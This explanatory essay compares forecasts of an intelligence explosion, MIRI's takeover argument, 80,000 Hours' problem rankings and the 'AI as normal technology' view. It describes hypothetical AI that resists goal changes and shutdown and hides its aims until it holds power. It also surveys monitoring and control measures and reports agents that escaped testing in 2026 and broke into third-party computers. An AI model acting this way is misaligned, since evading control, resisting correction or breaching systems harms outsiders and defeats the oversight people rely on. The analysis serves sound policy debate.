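Progress does not rise in proportion to research effort, because people make the easy discoveries first and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Using an economic growth model that allows for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a hundred years of progress in ten would take a roughly 600-fold rise in research effort over the decade, a little less than a doubling every year. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it has caught up with human effort, which compounds to about ten million-fold in a decade. That is a thousand times the requirement, so their projection could be too high by that factor and still allow a century of progress in a decade. (Elsewhere they give ten billion-fold for what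 looks like a similar scenario.)

That margin looks comfortable, but the allowance for experiments is a guess. A drug trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years, however many AI systems work on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the overall pace depends on the average field rather than the slowest, that mathematics and computer simulation could advance much faster, and that abundant thinking would help people choose better experiments. These are good reasons to expect some acceleration, but they don't establish how much.

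Recursive self-improvement matters less to this argument than its fame suggests. If one generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, which then manages only a 1.5-fold improvement, and so on, progress will surge briefly and then slow. It keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a feedback loop in software is about as likely as not. Their conservative scenario doesn't require one, but it does require AI to match human researchers, so it depends mostly on step 1.

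To show how this pace would affect decision-makers, they compress the last century into the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and a bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier than the one reached over days.

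### Where the three versions part

MIRI argues that AI will not stop at human level, that a superintelligence will pursue goals persistently, that present methods will give it the wrong goals, and that it will be able to destroy us. Its leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. They want a worldwide halt until scientists agree that a superintelligence can be built safely. Their immediate demand is an "off switch", meaning the monitoring, legal powers and secure sites that governments would need to shut down frontier AI projects.

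MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the danger of an AI takeover but list many other challenges alongside it: new biological weapons, swarms of insect-sized drones, coups by whoever commands an automated army, a scramble for resources in space, and the question of what people would owe to digital minds that can suffer. They object to the assumption, common among people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on alignment because either AI takes over or an obedient superintelligence solves the remaining problems.

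We can't leave all of these problems to an obedient superintelligence, because some would arrive before it did and others have solutions that would no longer be available by then. For example, the United States and China could agree today that whichever builds superintelligence first will share power and respect the other's sovereignty. Both have reason to agree now because neither knows which of them will win, and most governments would value a guaranteed fifth of the world's future power more than a one-in-five chance of having all of it. Once one side has won, it has little reason to sign such an agreement.

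Some of the two groups' advice is opposite. MacAskill and Moorhouse want decision-makers to have superintelligent advisers as early as possible, whereas MIRI does not want anyone to build them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest speeding up research on algorithms now, so that the fastest period starts sooner and the improvements are spread over more years. This is one of their three ways to make that period less frantic. If MIRI is right, starting sooner would only bring the catastrophe forward.

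Unlike MIRI, which makes a forecast, 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how pressing they are. Its list, as reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours' List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026), puts power-seeking AI systems first, extreme concentration of power second and engineered pandemics third. According to 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), AI has been at the top since 2016, though the entry used to be mainly about systems whose goals conflict with human interests. Qureshi's case for preparing requires much less certainty than MIRI's, since she argues that even a 10 per cent chance of a rapid transformation would be reason enough.

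### How a less likely problem can rank higher

The method behind the ranking is simple enough to try out. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks the good that an extra dollar or worker does into three factors:

- scale, or how much better the world would be if somebody solved the whole problem;
- solvability (the website also calls it tractability), or what fraction of the problem people would solve by doubling the effort now going into it;
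- neglectedness, or how little effort is going into it already.

Multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra unit of effort. The scores are on a logarithmic scale where two extra points mean ten times as much, so one can add them instead of multiplying.

Two invented problems face a world of 10 billion people. Marsh fever is a disease that certainly destroys 10 million years of healthy life every year. Runaway AI will probably never happen, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that it kills everybody. Extinction would destroy 10 billion years of healthy life for each year that people would otherwise have lived.

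| | Marsh fever | Runaway AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | certain | 1 in 100 |
| Healthy years lost per year if it does | 10 million | 10 billion |
| Expected loss per year | 10 million | 100 million |
| **Scale score** | 10 | 12 |
| Fraction that doubled spending would solve | 10% | 1% |
| **Solvability score** | 6 | 4 |
| Present spending per year | $10 billion | $100 million |
| **Neglectedness score** | 2 | 6 |
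| **Total** | 18 | 22 |

Doubling spending on the fever costs another $10 billion and is certain to save a million healthy years of life annually, at $10,000 per healthy year. Doubling spending on AI costs another $100 million and saves the same number on average, at $100 per healthy year. The extra spending on AI therefore saves a hundred times as many healthy years per dollar on average, which is what a four-point lead means.

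None of this counts people who have not been born. 80,000 Hours does count them, so it treats extinction as a special case. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* compares a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone. For people alive today, the second war is about 1 per cent worse, but it also prevents every later generation. The official scoring table gives 14 points for removing a 1 per cent risk of extinction. With that score instead of 12, AI would rank as a thousand times more pressing than malaria.

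Small changes to the inputs can undo the result. The two problems would tie at 18 if the chance of runaway AI were 1 in 10,000, or if doubled spending solved only a ten-thousandth of the AI problem. 80,000 Hours says that this second input, solvability, is typically the hardest to score because it concerns the future. One can count the lives that past programmes against a disease have saved, but the score for a superintelligence that does not exist yet is a judgement call. Anyone who shares MIRI's pessimism about alignment research should presumably set it low, at least for that kind of work.

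A problem's ranking also depends on how it is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to rank above a broad one, and that a motivated person could move a problem up or down by redefining it. "AI" covers takeover by machines, takeover by dictators and much else, each with its own solvability, so a high score for one doesn't carry over to the rest.

The ranking depends less on 80,000 Hours' values than one might expect. The organisation says on its list page that if it cared about neither future generations nor animals, but still expected transformative AGI as soon as 2030, AI would plausibly stay at or near the top because of the threat to people alive now. If it also gave up its view of AGI and its willingness to back uncertain projects, global health might come first. It has not actively investigated problems unrelated to AI since April 2025, so its comparison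 of AI with malaria will get less reliable over time.

The list ranks problems by how useful one more person working on them would be, which is different from what Gates asked Congress to do. 80,000 Hours doesn't want everyone to work on AI, and it says it would have to move these problems down the list if working on them were common sense. In this form, the claim that AI is a priority depends on AI being underrated, so it would stop being true if enough people came to believe it.

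### Why people might underrate AI

People who hold this view think most others have not grasped how much AI could change the world. They give four main explanations for this, some better supported by evidence than others.

Poor intuition for exponential growth is the best-supported explanation. MIRI notes that many takeover scenarios involve machines or microbes that copy themselves, which can go from undetectable to everywhere in surprisingly few doublings. Thirty-three doublings turn one into more than eight billion. MIRI cites no studies, but psychologists have known about this weakness for decades. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an exponentially rising index of pollution and asked them to continue it, and most of the guesses were far too low. In 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans tended to think the coronavirus was spreading linearly, and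 that correcting this made them more willing to support social distancing. Neither experiment was about AI, where people also disagree about whether the growth will last, so someone who expects it to level off may still understand exponentials.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about gradual exposure, or "boiling the frog". If each new model is only slightly better than the last, there may never be a day when everybody agrees that something serious has begun. There is some indirect evidence for this worry. In 2019, Frances Moore and colleagues analysed more than two billion Twitter posts and found that people stop remarking on unusual temperatures after a few years of them. It seems reasonable to expect something similar with AI, although the study was only about weather. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose choosing a trigger in advance, such as the point at which AI has automated half the work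 of machine-learning researchers.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI's lack of precedent leads people to underrate its danger. MIRI says that people are used to unintelligent machines and intelligent humans, so they force AI into one category or the other. It calls this availability bias, after Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's finding in the 1970s that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. No real machine has ever taken over a country, so the bias could make people underrate the danger. But nearly everyone can picture a robot uprising from films, so the same bias could make them overrate it.

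The remaining explanation, which also involves cinema, is that people dismiss warnings that sound like fiction. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, first admits that extinction by super-intelligent robots is a staple of outlandish science fiction, then calls Bostrom's version worth taking very seriously. Holden Karnofsky concedes in *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* that talk of machines with goals can make the whole topic "sound wacky and out-of-nowhere". Both remarks are impressions rather than measurements, and the way people write the warnings may also be part of the problem. One reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *The problem* complained of bombast in lines such as the claim that AI systems "routinely blow humans out of the water".

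All four explanations start from the premise that people underrate AI. Another commenter there gave a simpler reason, that many people think superintelligence is impossible. That is a disagreement about step 1, and explaining why the other side holds its view can't settle it.

### How soon?

AI researchers have expected human-level machines since the 1950s, and Good's deadline passed in 2000. 80,000 Hours answers that the early forecasters were wrong about the date but not necessarily about the possibility, since human brains show that ordinary matter can be intelligent. It adds that sceptics have a poor record too. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that systems trained like ChatGPT would never be able to predict what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, but they now do this easily.

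This is a fair reply to anyone who says it will never happen, but the case that it will happen soon has to come from trends. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that the length of the machine-learning tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. If that trend continued, within three to six years AI could complete tasks that take a human expert a month, and the research group METR has since measured faster doubling. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such tests use well-defined tasks with quick feedback. Real researchers have to choose among directions, coordinate with other teams, and wait days to learn whether an idea worked.

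They also expect training runs to grow roughly another 10,000-fold before electricity limits them, probably well within a decade. If that growth produces AGI, it will do so soon. If it doesn't, one of the main sources of progress will slow just as the easy gains run out, and the wait for AGI could be long. They think better algorithms could sustain progress, which is possible but harder to extrapolate than the number of chips.

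Defenders of this view usually fall back on the argument that certainty isn't necessary. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance, which has to be bought before a fire starts. The comparison suits their proposals, such as training civil servants to use AI or drafting rules for space, because little would be lost if the intelligence explosion never came. It suits a worldwide ban on building superintelligence less well. A ban would give up large benefits if AI turned out to be safe and useful, so MIRI's case depends on a high estimate of the danger in a way that MacAskill and Moorhouse's does not.

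### From capability to loss of control

MIRI has a separate argument for why a very capable AI would turn on people, which the first three steps don't establish. Its favourite example is Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. If someone blocks its plan, Stockfish finds another, and it never plays more weakly to spare its opponent. MIRI thinks that solving long problems is practically the same thing as this kind of persistence, so a customer who wants an AI to run a project for months is asking for that persistence. A person who tries to change the AI's goal then becomes an obstacle, and Bostrom's point about staying switched on and acquiring resources applies.

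Stockfish is also a good example for the other side. It plays to win but doesn't try to stop its opponent from closing the laptop, because the laptop isn't part of the game. Other systems could likewise be relentless within their task and indifferent to everything else. MIRI would answer that for an AI working in the real world, the laptop is part of the environment it acts in. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* accepts that some goals would keep a system's behaviour within tight limits, but considers such systems unlikely to be valuable. This claim about the market may be wrong for many uses.

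There is also some tension in MIRI's case. Companies train today's models partly by having people rate their answers and rewarding the kinds they like. MIRI complains that this encourages local behaviours and does not produce a consistent agent with the intended goal. If so, it is less clear why training should produce a consistent agent with some other goal. MIRI expects persistence to grow as companies train models on longer tasks, and says that OpenAI's o1 was already more tenacious than earlier models.

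Even if AI systems do become persistent in pursuing goals, those goals could still be good ones. MIRI doubts this because of what happened with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste served its purpose until people invented junk food. Developers have advantages over evolution, since they can test a model and retrain it if they dislike the results. But they can only run those tests while the model has no chance of taking over, and its behavior then tells them little about what it would do with more power. The first informative test would come once the model had that power, when a failure could let it take over.

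## The view that AI is a powerful but normal technology

MIRI worries about a model that behaves well until somebody gives it real power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anybody would give a model that much power before it had proved reliable in smaller jobs. They imagine sending a robot to the shop for paperclips with orders to be as quick as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they considered letting it run a factory.

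*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of more than 15,000 words, appeared in April 2025. According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), it came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents become better than people at virtually every task within two years. The timing was a coincidence, but readers have since treated the two as rival accounts of the future.

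### What they mean by "normal"

For Narayanan and Kapoor, calling AI normal technology is a description, a prediction and a prescription:

- Description: present AI systems are tools, and thinking of them as humanlike minds is neither accurate nor useful for understanding their effects on society.
- Prediction: this will stay true for the foreseeable future, and AI will transform the economy over decades rather than years.
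- Prescription: people should stay in control of AI, and they can do so without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will turn out to be a normal technology depends partly on whether people do what they recommend. They think human choices could lead to very different futures, even the one in *AI 2027*. This view is sensible, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because a bad outcome could mean either that they were wrong or that nobody took their advice.

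"AI as Normal Technology" counts even transformative technologies as normal, including electricity, the internet and the machinery of the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions, crowded cities and the rise of socialism. The paper accepts that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. It predicts that more and more human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it, a change it compares to the decline of manual labour.

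In September 2025 they published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, partly to correct readers who had taken the original essay's title to mean that AI was unremarkable. They wrote that in an ideal world they would have called the essay "AI as Technology". In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that "normal" seemed the wrong word if Narayanan expects something very much like AGI within a few decades, able to replace people in much of what they do.

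Narayanan and Kapoor mainly deny that the challenge is unprecedented. They could agree with Gates that AI will cause a great upheaval, and with Sanders that a few rich companies might take most of the gains, and still think that the history of earlier technologies is the best guide to what happens next.

### Four stages, each with its own pace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a laboratory to society into stages. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, counts four:

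1. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. This stage can be fast, although researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas and spent decades neglecting the neural networks that AI now depends on.
2. Innovation turns a method into a product, such as a code editor that uses a language model. A product has to be reliable as well as capable. The program AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took over two decades, because mistakes on real roads can kill people.
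3. Early adoption is the stage at which individuals learn what the product is good for and change their habits. Having access to a product isn't the same as using it: almost a year after ChatGPT gained its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of users turned to them on a given day.
4. Adaptation is the stage at which firms reorganise and governments change the rules. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see what the delay costs.

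Suppose, for illustration, that a method takes two years to invent, three to turn into a product, five for people to learn and twenty for firms and laws to adapt to. An AI that could invent such methods instantly would cut the total from thirty years to twenty-eight. The sum is crude, because in practice the stages overlap and influence one another, but it shows roughly why a laboratory breakthrough does not worry Narayanan and Kapoor much. Disappointing results do not encourage them either. When OpenAI's GPT-5 underwhelmed people in August 2025 and some of them warmed to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that these new supporters might have misunderstood it, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep improving quickly.

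Their main example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to the machines, so the machines had to stand near the shaft. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else, which saved them little. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor, because engineers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work.

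Nobody had a blueprint for such a factory, so firms in each industry had to experiment. They changed their buildings, how they controlled production, and how they hired and trained workers, who now had more autonomy. According to the economic historian Paul David, whose account Narayanan and Kapoor follow, the effect of electric power was still barely visible in productivity statistics nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* puts the delay between the invention of electric motors and the transformation of factories at about 50 years.

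In medicine and other fields where errors are dangerous, caution slows the adoption of AI further. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so in testing it had in effect been copying the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Narayanan and colleagues had earlier examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

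Some of these limits would apply to any AI system, however capable. In a follow-up essay on AGI, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI medical researcher could replace a human one only if societies let it run large experiments on people. They think societies should not and will not allow this.

### Could AI do the adapting?

The factory example is weak because an electric motor could not redesign the building around it, while an AI system might be able to redesign the workplace that adopts it. It could study how an insurance office works, write the new software, retrain the staff and answer their questions, which would speed up the stages that are supposed to slow its adoption. Gates's point that AI takes instructions in ordinary language on devices people already own also suggests that the third stage would be shorter.

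Narayanan and Kapoor answer that earlier technology has already sped up the easy parts of most work, so the parts that are still slow are usually slow for other reasons, such as regulation. They add that in fields like law, faster work can simply escalate a contest, because neither side of a lawsuit gains much if both can write twice as many documents.

This answer works for only some obstacles. AI can plausibly supply missing knowledge, and the factory owners' main problem was that nobody yet knew how to arrange an electric factory. But AI can't vote in a legislature or speed up a long drug trial. Where existing firms refuse to reorganise, new ones could start with AI and take their customers, at least in industries that don't require a licence. An estimate based on electric factories is therefore probably too long for lightly regulated office work to reorganise around AI, though it may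 be about right for hospitals.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 LessWrong post, objects instead that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and reveals little about the technology itself. It argues that a transformation could take fifty years and still be unlike any before it, because AI does some of the thinking that earlier tools only helped people do. The post accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about the labour market of 2035.

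Narayanan and Kapoor would probably not see this as a refutation, because their central assumption is that AI is similar enough to past technologies for the usual patterns to apply unless specific evidence suggests otherwise. But the blogger is right that the usual patterns can't rule out an exception. An example from Roots of Progress could support either side. As railways spread, the number of horses in America rose, because trains could not take goods the last few miles to farms and houses. The number fell in the twentieth century, once motor vehicles could make those short trips too.

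### Power matters more than intelligence

The second part of the essay is about control. People who expect an intelligence explosion often place animals, humans and future AI on a single scale of increasing intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor think this scale measures the wrong thing, and they focus instead on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their ancestors from before farming, but their knowledge and tools now allow them to alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another of these tools.

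Narayanan and Kapoor then describe the feared disaster in two steps. AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and systems with a lot of power escape human control. MIRI expects the first step to happen regardless, so it hopes to avoid disaster by giving the systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by limiting what a system can do, whatever its goals are.

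Engineers already have many ways to control AI systems. An organisation can give a program access only to the files it needs for its task, a rule that security specialists call least privilege. It can make actions reversible, watch for unusual behaviour, have a simpler and more reliable system supervise a more capable one, and build in an automatic stop like those that regulators imposed on stock exchanges after the "flash crash" of 2010. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want to rely on a person approving every action, because that person would soon approve everything without looking.

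They also expect the market to help, since a badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth buying. They cite self-driving cars as a case where this worked. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, pulled ahead of Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber sold its self-driving unit. Their counterexample is social media, where harms are hard to trace to a recommendation algorithm and regulators acted late. They concede that some uses of AI will turn out more like social media. They also leave out military AI, which is a serious omission, as the LessWrong blogger suggests by pointing out that the US armed forces already use AI widely.

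The essay claims there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. The blogger objects that this is true by definition, since any improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the people using it. Chess seems to support the objection. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one human and one computer, which for years could beat the best computers. The blogger says that by about 2013 the human no longer contributed anything to the team.

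Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated the chess example, arguing that chess rewards fast calculation and few real tasks do. But the blogger also mentions predicting the shapes of proteins, where speed was not the obstacle. Human methods had stalled at about 40 per cent accuracy, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent. This makes it harder to believe that people are close to the limit in most fields. It doesn't weaken the argument about power, however, because AlphaFold predicts protein shapes for biologists and has no control over anything.

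### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, trying to keep it in as few hands as possible would make matters worse. They call this approach nonproliferation, after the treaties on nuclear weapons. Governments could license developers, restrict chip exports, and ban open-weight models, which anyone can download. Such measures seem natural if AI is the most dangerous thing humanity has made, but Narayanan and Kapoor think governments could hardly enforce them even then.

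When everybody depends on the same few models, a flaw in one affects users everywhere, just as computer worms in the 2000s spread through Microsoft Windows. Restricting AI development to a few firms would also give those firms power over everyone else and stop outside researchers from examining the most capable models. Defenders would lose tools, while criminals would ignore the rules. A single leak, or a cheaper way of training models, could defeat the restrictions when nobody had prepared for them to fail.

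They prefer resilience, which the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens define as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Fraudulent email is the clearest example. A model asked to write a persuasive message cannot distinguish a salesman from a thief, so training it to refuse would either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against the thief whether or not he used AI. Similarly, laboratories that make DNA to order can screen the orders, whether a person or an AI designed the sequence.

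Most of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend should help however AI develops. These include research on risks, protection for whistleblowers, early-warning systems and more technical expertise in government, and people who fear superintelligence could support all of them. The two sides conflict over other measures, such as releasing open models and having several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course, but a government can't take back an open model after many people have downloaded it.

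They also object on principle, arguing that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They put the extinction scenarios in this category. A reviewer for Jotwell, which publishes appreciations of legal scholarship, points out that the argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. According to a sympathetic essay for the publisher O'Reilly, the belief that AI is unprecedented has already shaped government policy and investment.

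### When does a danger justify extraordinary powers?

In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor defended resilience as a policy in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but not about safety. Thompson thought AI was abnormal because its dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers, and he concluded that governments may need extraordinary powers to keep products off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor begin by conceding that slow diffusion doesn't protect anyone from attackers, because a criminal does not have to wait for an organisation to reorganise. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

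They call an intervention extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. The more of these features a measure has, the more justification it needs. The bill that Sanders introduced in September 2026 has the first feature but not the third, since it has to pass Congress like any other. Whether it has the second is debatable. If a terrorist misused a model, its developer would be only indirectly to blame, but if the model itself escaped control, it would be hard to think of anyone more responsible than the developer.

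Some historical examples support their view. In the 1990s the American government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. Programs that find security flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than an intruder does. Nuclear treaties were enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent requirement, and that rivals catch up with the leading models within months.

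Narayanan and Kapoor do not promise an easy transition. In 2000 a 15-year-old brought down some of the largest sites on the web, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. A few months' delay could help such places prepare, so Narayanan and Kapoor have little objection to voluntary testing before a model's release. Their plan is weak because it requires many agencies and legislators to cooperate. They acknowledge that the US government is not known for this and that its record on resilience has been underwhelming. Someone could agree with everything they say about restrictions and still support restrictions as the only measure a president is likely to carry out.

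That same month, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) questioned Google's claim that its agents had built an entire operating system from one prompt for $916.92. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916*, they pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had not published the code, so nobody could check whether the agents had copied an existing system. They still accepted that there was growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

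### The break-ins of summer 2026

Two months later, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins by their agents. Some of what happened fits the normal-technology view. The agents got out because the barriers around them were inadequate, and building better barriers is ordinary security work. Stronger defences at Hugging Face would have helped as much against a human intruder as against OpenAI's agents. This is what Narayanan and Kapoor mean when they say the defences against misuse will also protect against misaligned AI.

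But the incidents count against the companion guide's central claim that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not while they develop it. These agents reached outsiders' computers while their developers were still testing them. The paperclip robot example is reassuring only if the early failures happen somewhere harmless, and these failures harmed a third party. The companies did discover the behaviour and could act on it, so the break-ins are not evidence that a system can hide its intentions until it is too late to respond.

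Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, though an important one. Developers have an advantage over a model because they can examine its inside, and they can use other AI systems to look for signs of deceit. The LessWrong blogger thinks it is hubris to assume that people can control any system they build. The developers' advantage depends on how well they can interpret what they find inside the model, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such interpretation needs more investment.

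Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more vulnerable on recursive self-improvement. Their essay treats it as unlikely to arrive in a single leap, and their guide adds that it would not produce a superintelligence anyway, because an AI cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. But they concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. A year later, Amodei cited early indications that it had begun. His statement is not proof, since he heads an AI company and the indications are early, but by their own account it should make people less confident in their thesis.

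### Predictions that may be failing

Most of the essay's predictions span decades, but two are easier to check. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. For forecasting, they reasoned that much of the future is a matter of chance and that good forecasters already get about as much as anyone can from the available information.

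Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting elections, so they are unlikely to have reached the limit of how well it can be done. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that biology has little to do with it, because people forecast well thanks to polls, training and computers, and will keep improving as those do. This clarifies their claim but leaves open whether a team of experts would add anything to a sufficiently good AI forecaster.

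The LessWrong blogger says events are already falsifying both predictions. The blogger cites figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, according to which language models have overtaken the median member of the public and trail the best human forecasters by about 20 per cent. If the trend continues, the models will match the best forecasters by mid-2027. That would not contradict the prediction about forecasting, which is only that AI will not do meaningfully better. But another year of improvement at the same rate would cast doubt on it.

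On persuasion, the blogger cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given some personal information about its opponent, was more persuasive than a human in most of the debates where the two weren't equally persuasive. People lose nothing by changing their opinion in a debate, so the experiment doesn't test the prediction. The blogger also mentions people who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Those people acted against their own interests, but we can't tell from their cases whether AI is better at this than a manipulative human, or how much the conversations contributed. The evidence against the second prediction is therefore weaker than the evidence against the first, partly because nobody could ethically run the experiment that would settle it.

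### The most likely future and the worst one

Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing what they see as the median outcome. Someone could agree that a normal future is most likely and still want to prepare for other outcomes, for the reasons Qureshi gives.

One of their two replies is that nobody has a sound basis for putting a number on the chance of an AI catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the danger to be zero. This happened with an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements ruled it out. The blogger answers that AI is more like nuclear war, where the outcome depends on many people's decisions and can't be determined in advance by measurement.

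The other reply is that resilience is itself a kind of insurance, because it would help in more than one future. This is persuasive for disasters that leave somebody to recover, such as a cyberattack on hospitals or even a severe pandemic. Resilience offers much less against a superintelligence that can defeat the defences, and here Narayanan and Kapoor rely on their belief that no such system is coming. They acknowledge in the guide that, because the parts of their view depend on one another, if they are wrong they will probably be wrong "wholesale" and not just slightly.

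## The view that the claim serves AI companies and hides present harms

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the policies that alarm about AI encourages. Other critics ask who profits from the alarm and whose problems it pushes aside. Many of them study harm that automated systems have already done without being smarter than people. In the Netherlands, tax officials used an algorithm to help choose which families to investigate for benefit fraud, and wrongly ordered thousands of parents to pay back money. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition program picked out her photograph.

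These critics often combine two arguments. The self-interest argument is that alarm advertises the power of a company's product and gives its executives a role in policy discussions. The distraction argument is that alarm draws attention away from present harms. Either could be true without the other, so they need separate evidence.

### The critics' case

Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, starts with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking was dangerous. They decided to call for more research instead of disputing the findings directly. Other industries copied them. In a court case in March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that there was too little evidence to blame the companies'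 products for addiction.

He says AI companies have a new method, which is to talk about much larger harms that have not happened yet. He finds the timing of the March 2023 letter suspicious because the EU was then negotiating the AI Act. He also says that none of the executives who signed it, including Musk, went on to pause. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, within four months of the letter.

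Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models, and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarizes her view that talk of extinction is a diversion by the same people who put their money into AI companies. She also questions the credibility of people who used to praise AI's potential and now warn about its dangers.

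Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the paper in that dispute, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, published *The AI Con* in 2025. They argue that people who expect AI to save the world and people who expect it to end the world both overestimate what the software can do and help to sell it. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, has argued since 2023 that stories about a machine uprising draw attention away from bias, lost jobs and the energy AI consumes.

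The critics' best point is that the danger politicians focus on affects whom they treat as experts. If they think the main danger is a superintelligence, they will naturally consult the people who know how to build one, most of whom work for a handful of companies. They also need to hear from parents when the concern is a program that falsely accuses parents of fraud. An editorial in *Nature* in June 2023 complained that the focus on superintelligence let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

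Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare DAIR's statement of its research philosophy with MIRI's *The Problem*. In MIRI's text, everyone loses if a superintelligence goes wrong, so the remedy is worldwide control. In DAIR's, the losers are marginalised communities, and the remedy is to let them shape or refuse a technology, even one that engineers could build. Someone who accepts DAIR's view will be suspicious of any claim that "humanity" faces a single challenge. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* raises a similar objection on behalf of poorer countries. It mentions the misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered before large language models existed, and argues that wealthy people who fear for the future can remain ignorant of present suffering.

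### What companies gain from alarm

There is some evidence that alarm is good publicity. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing model, but held back the full version for fear of misuse. Newspapers ran stories about a program too dangerous to release, which made it sound impressive. OpenAI released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

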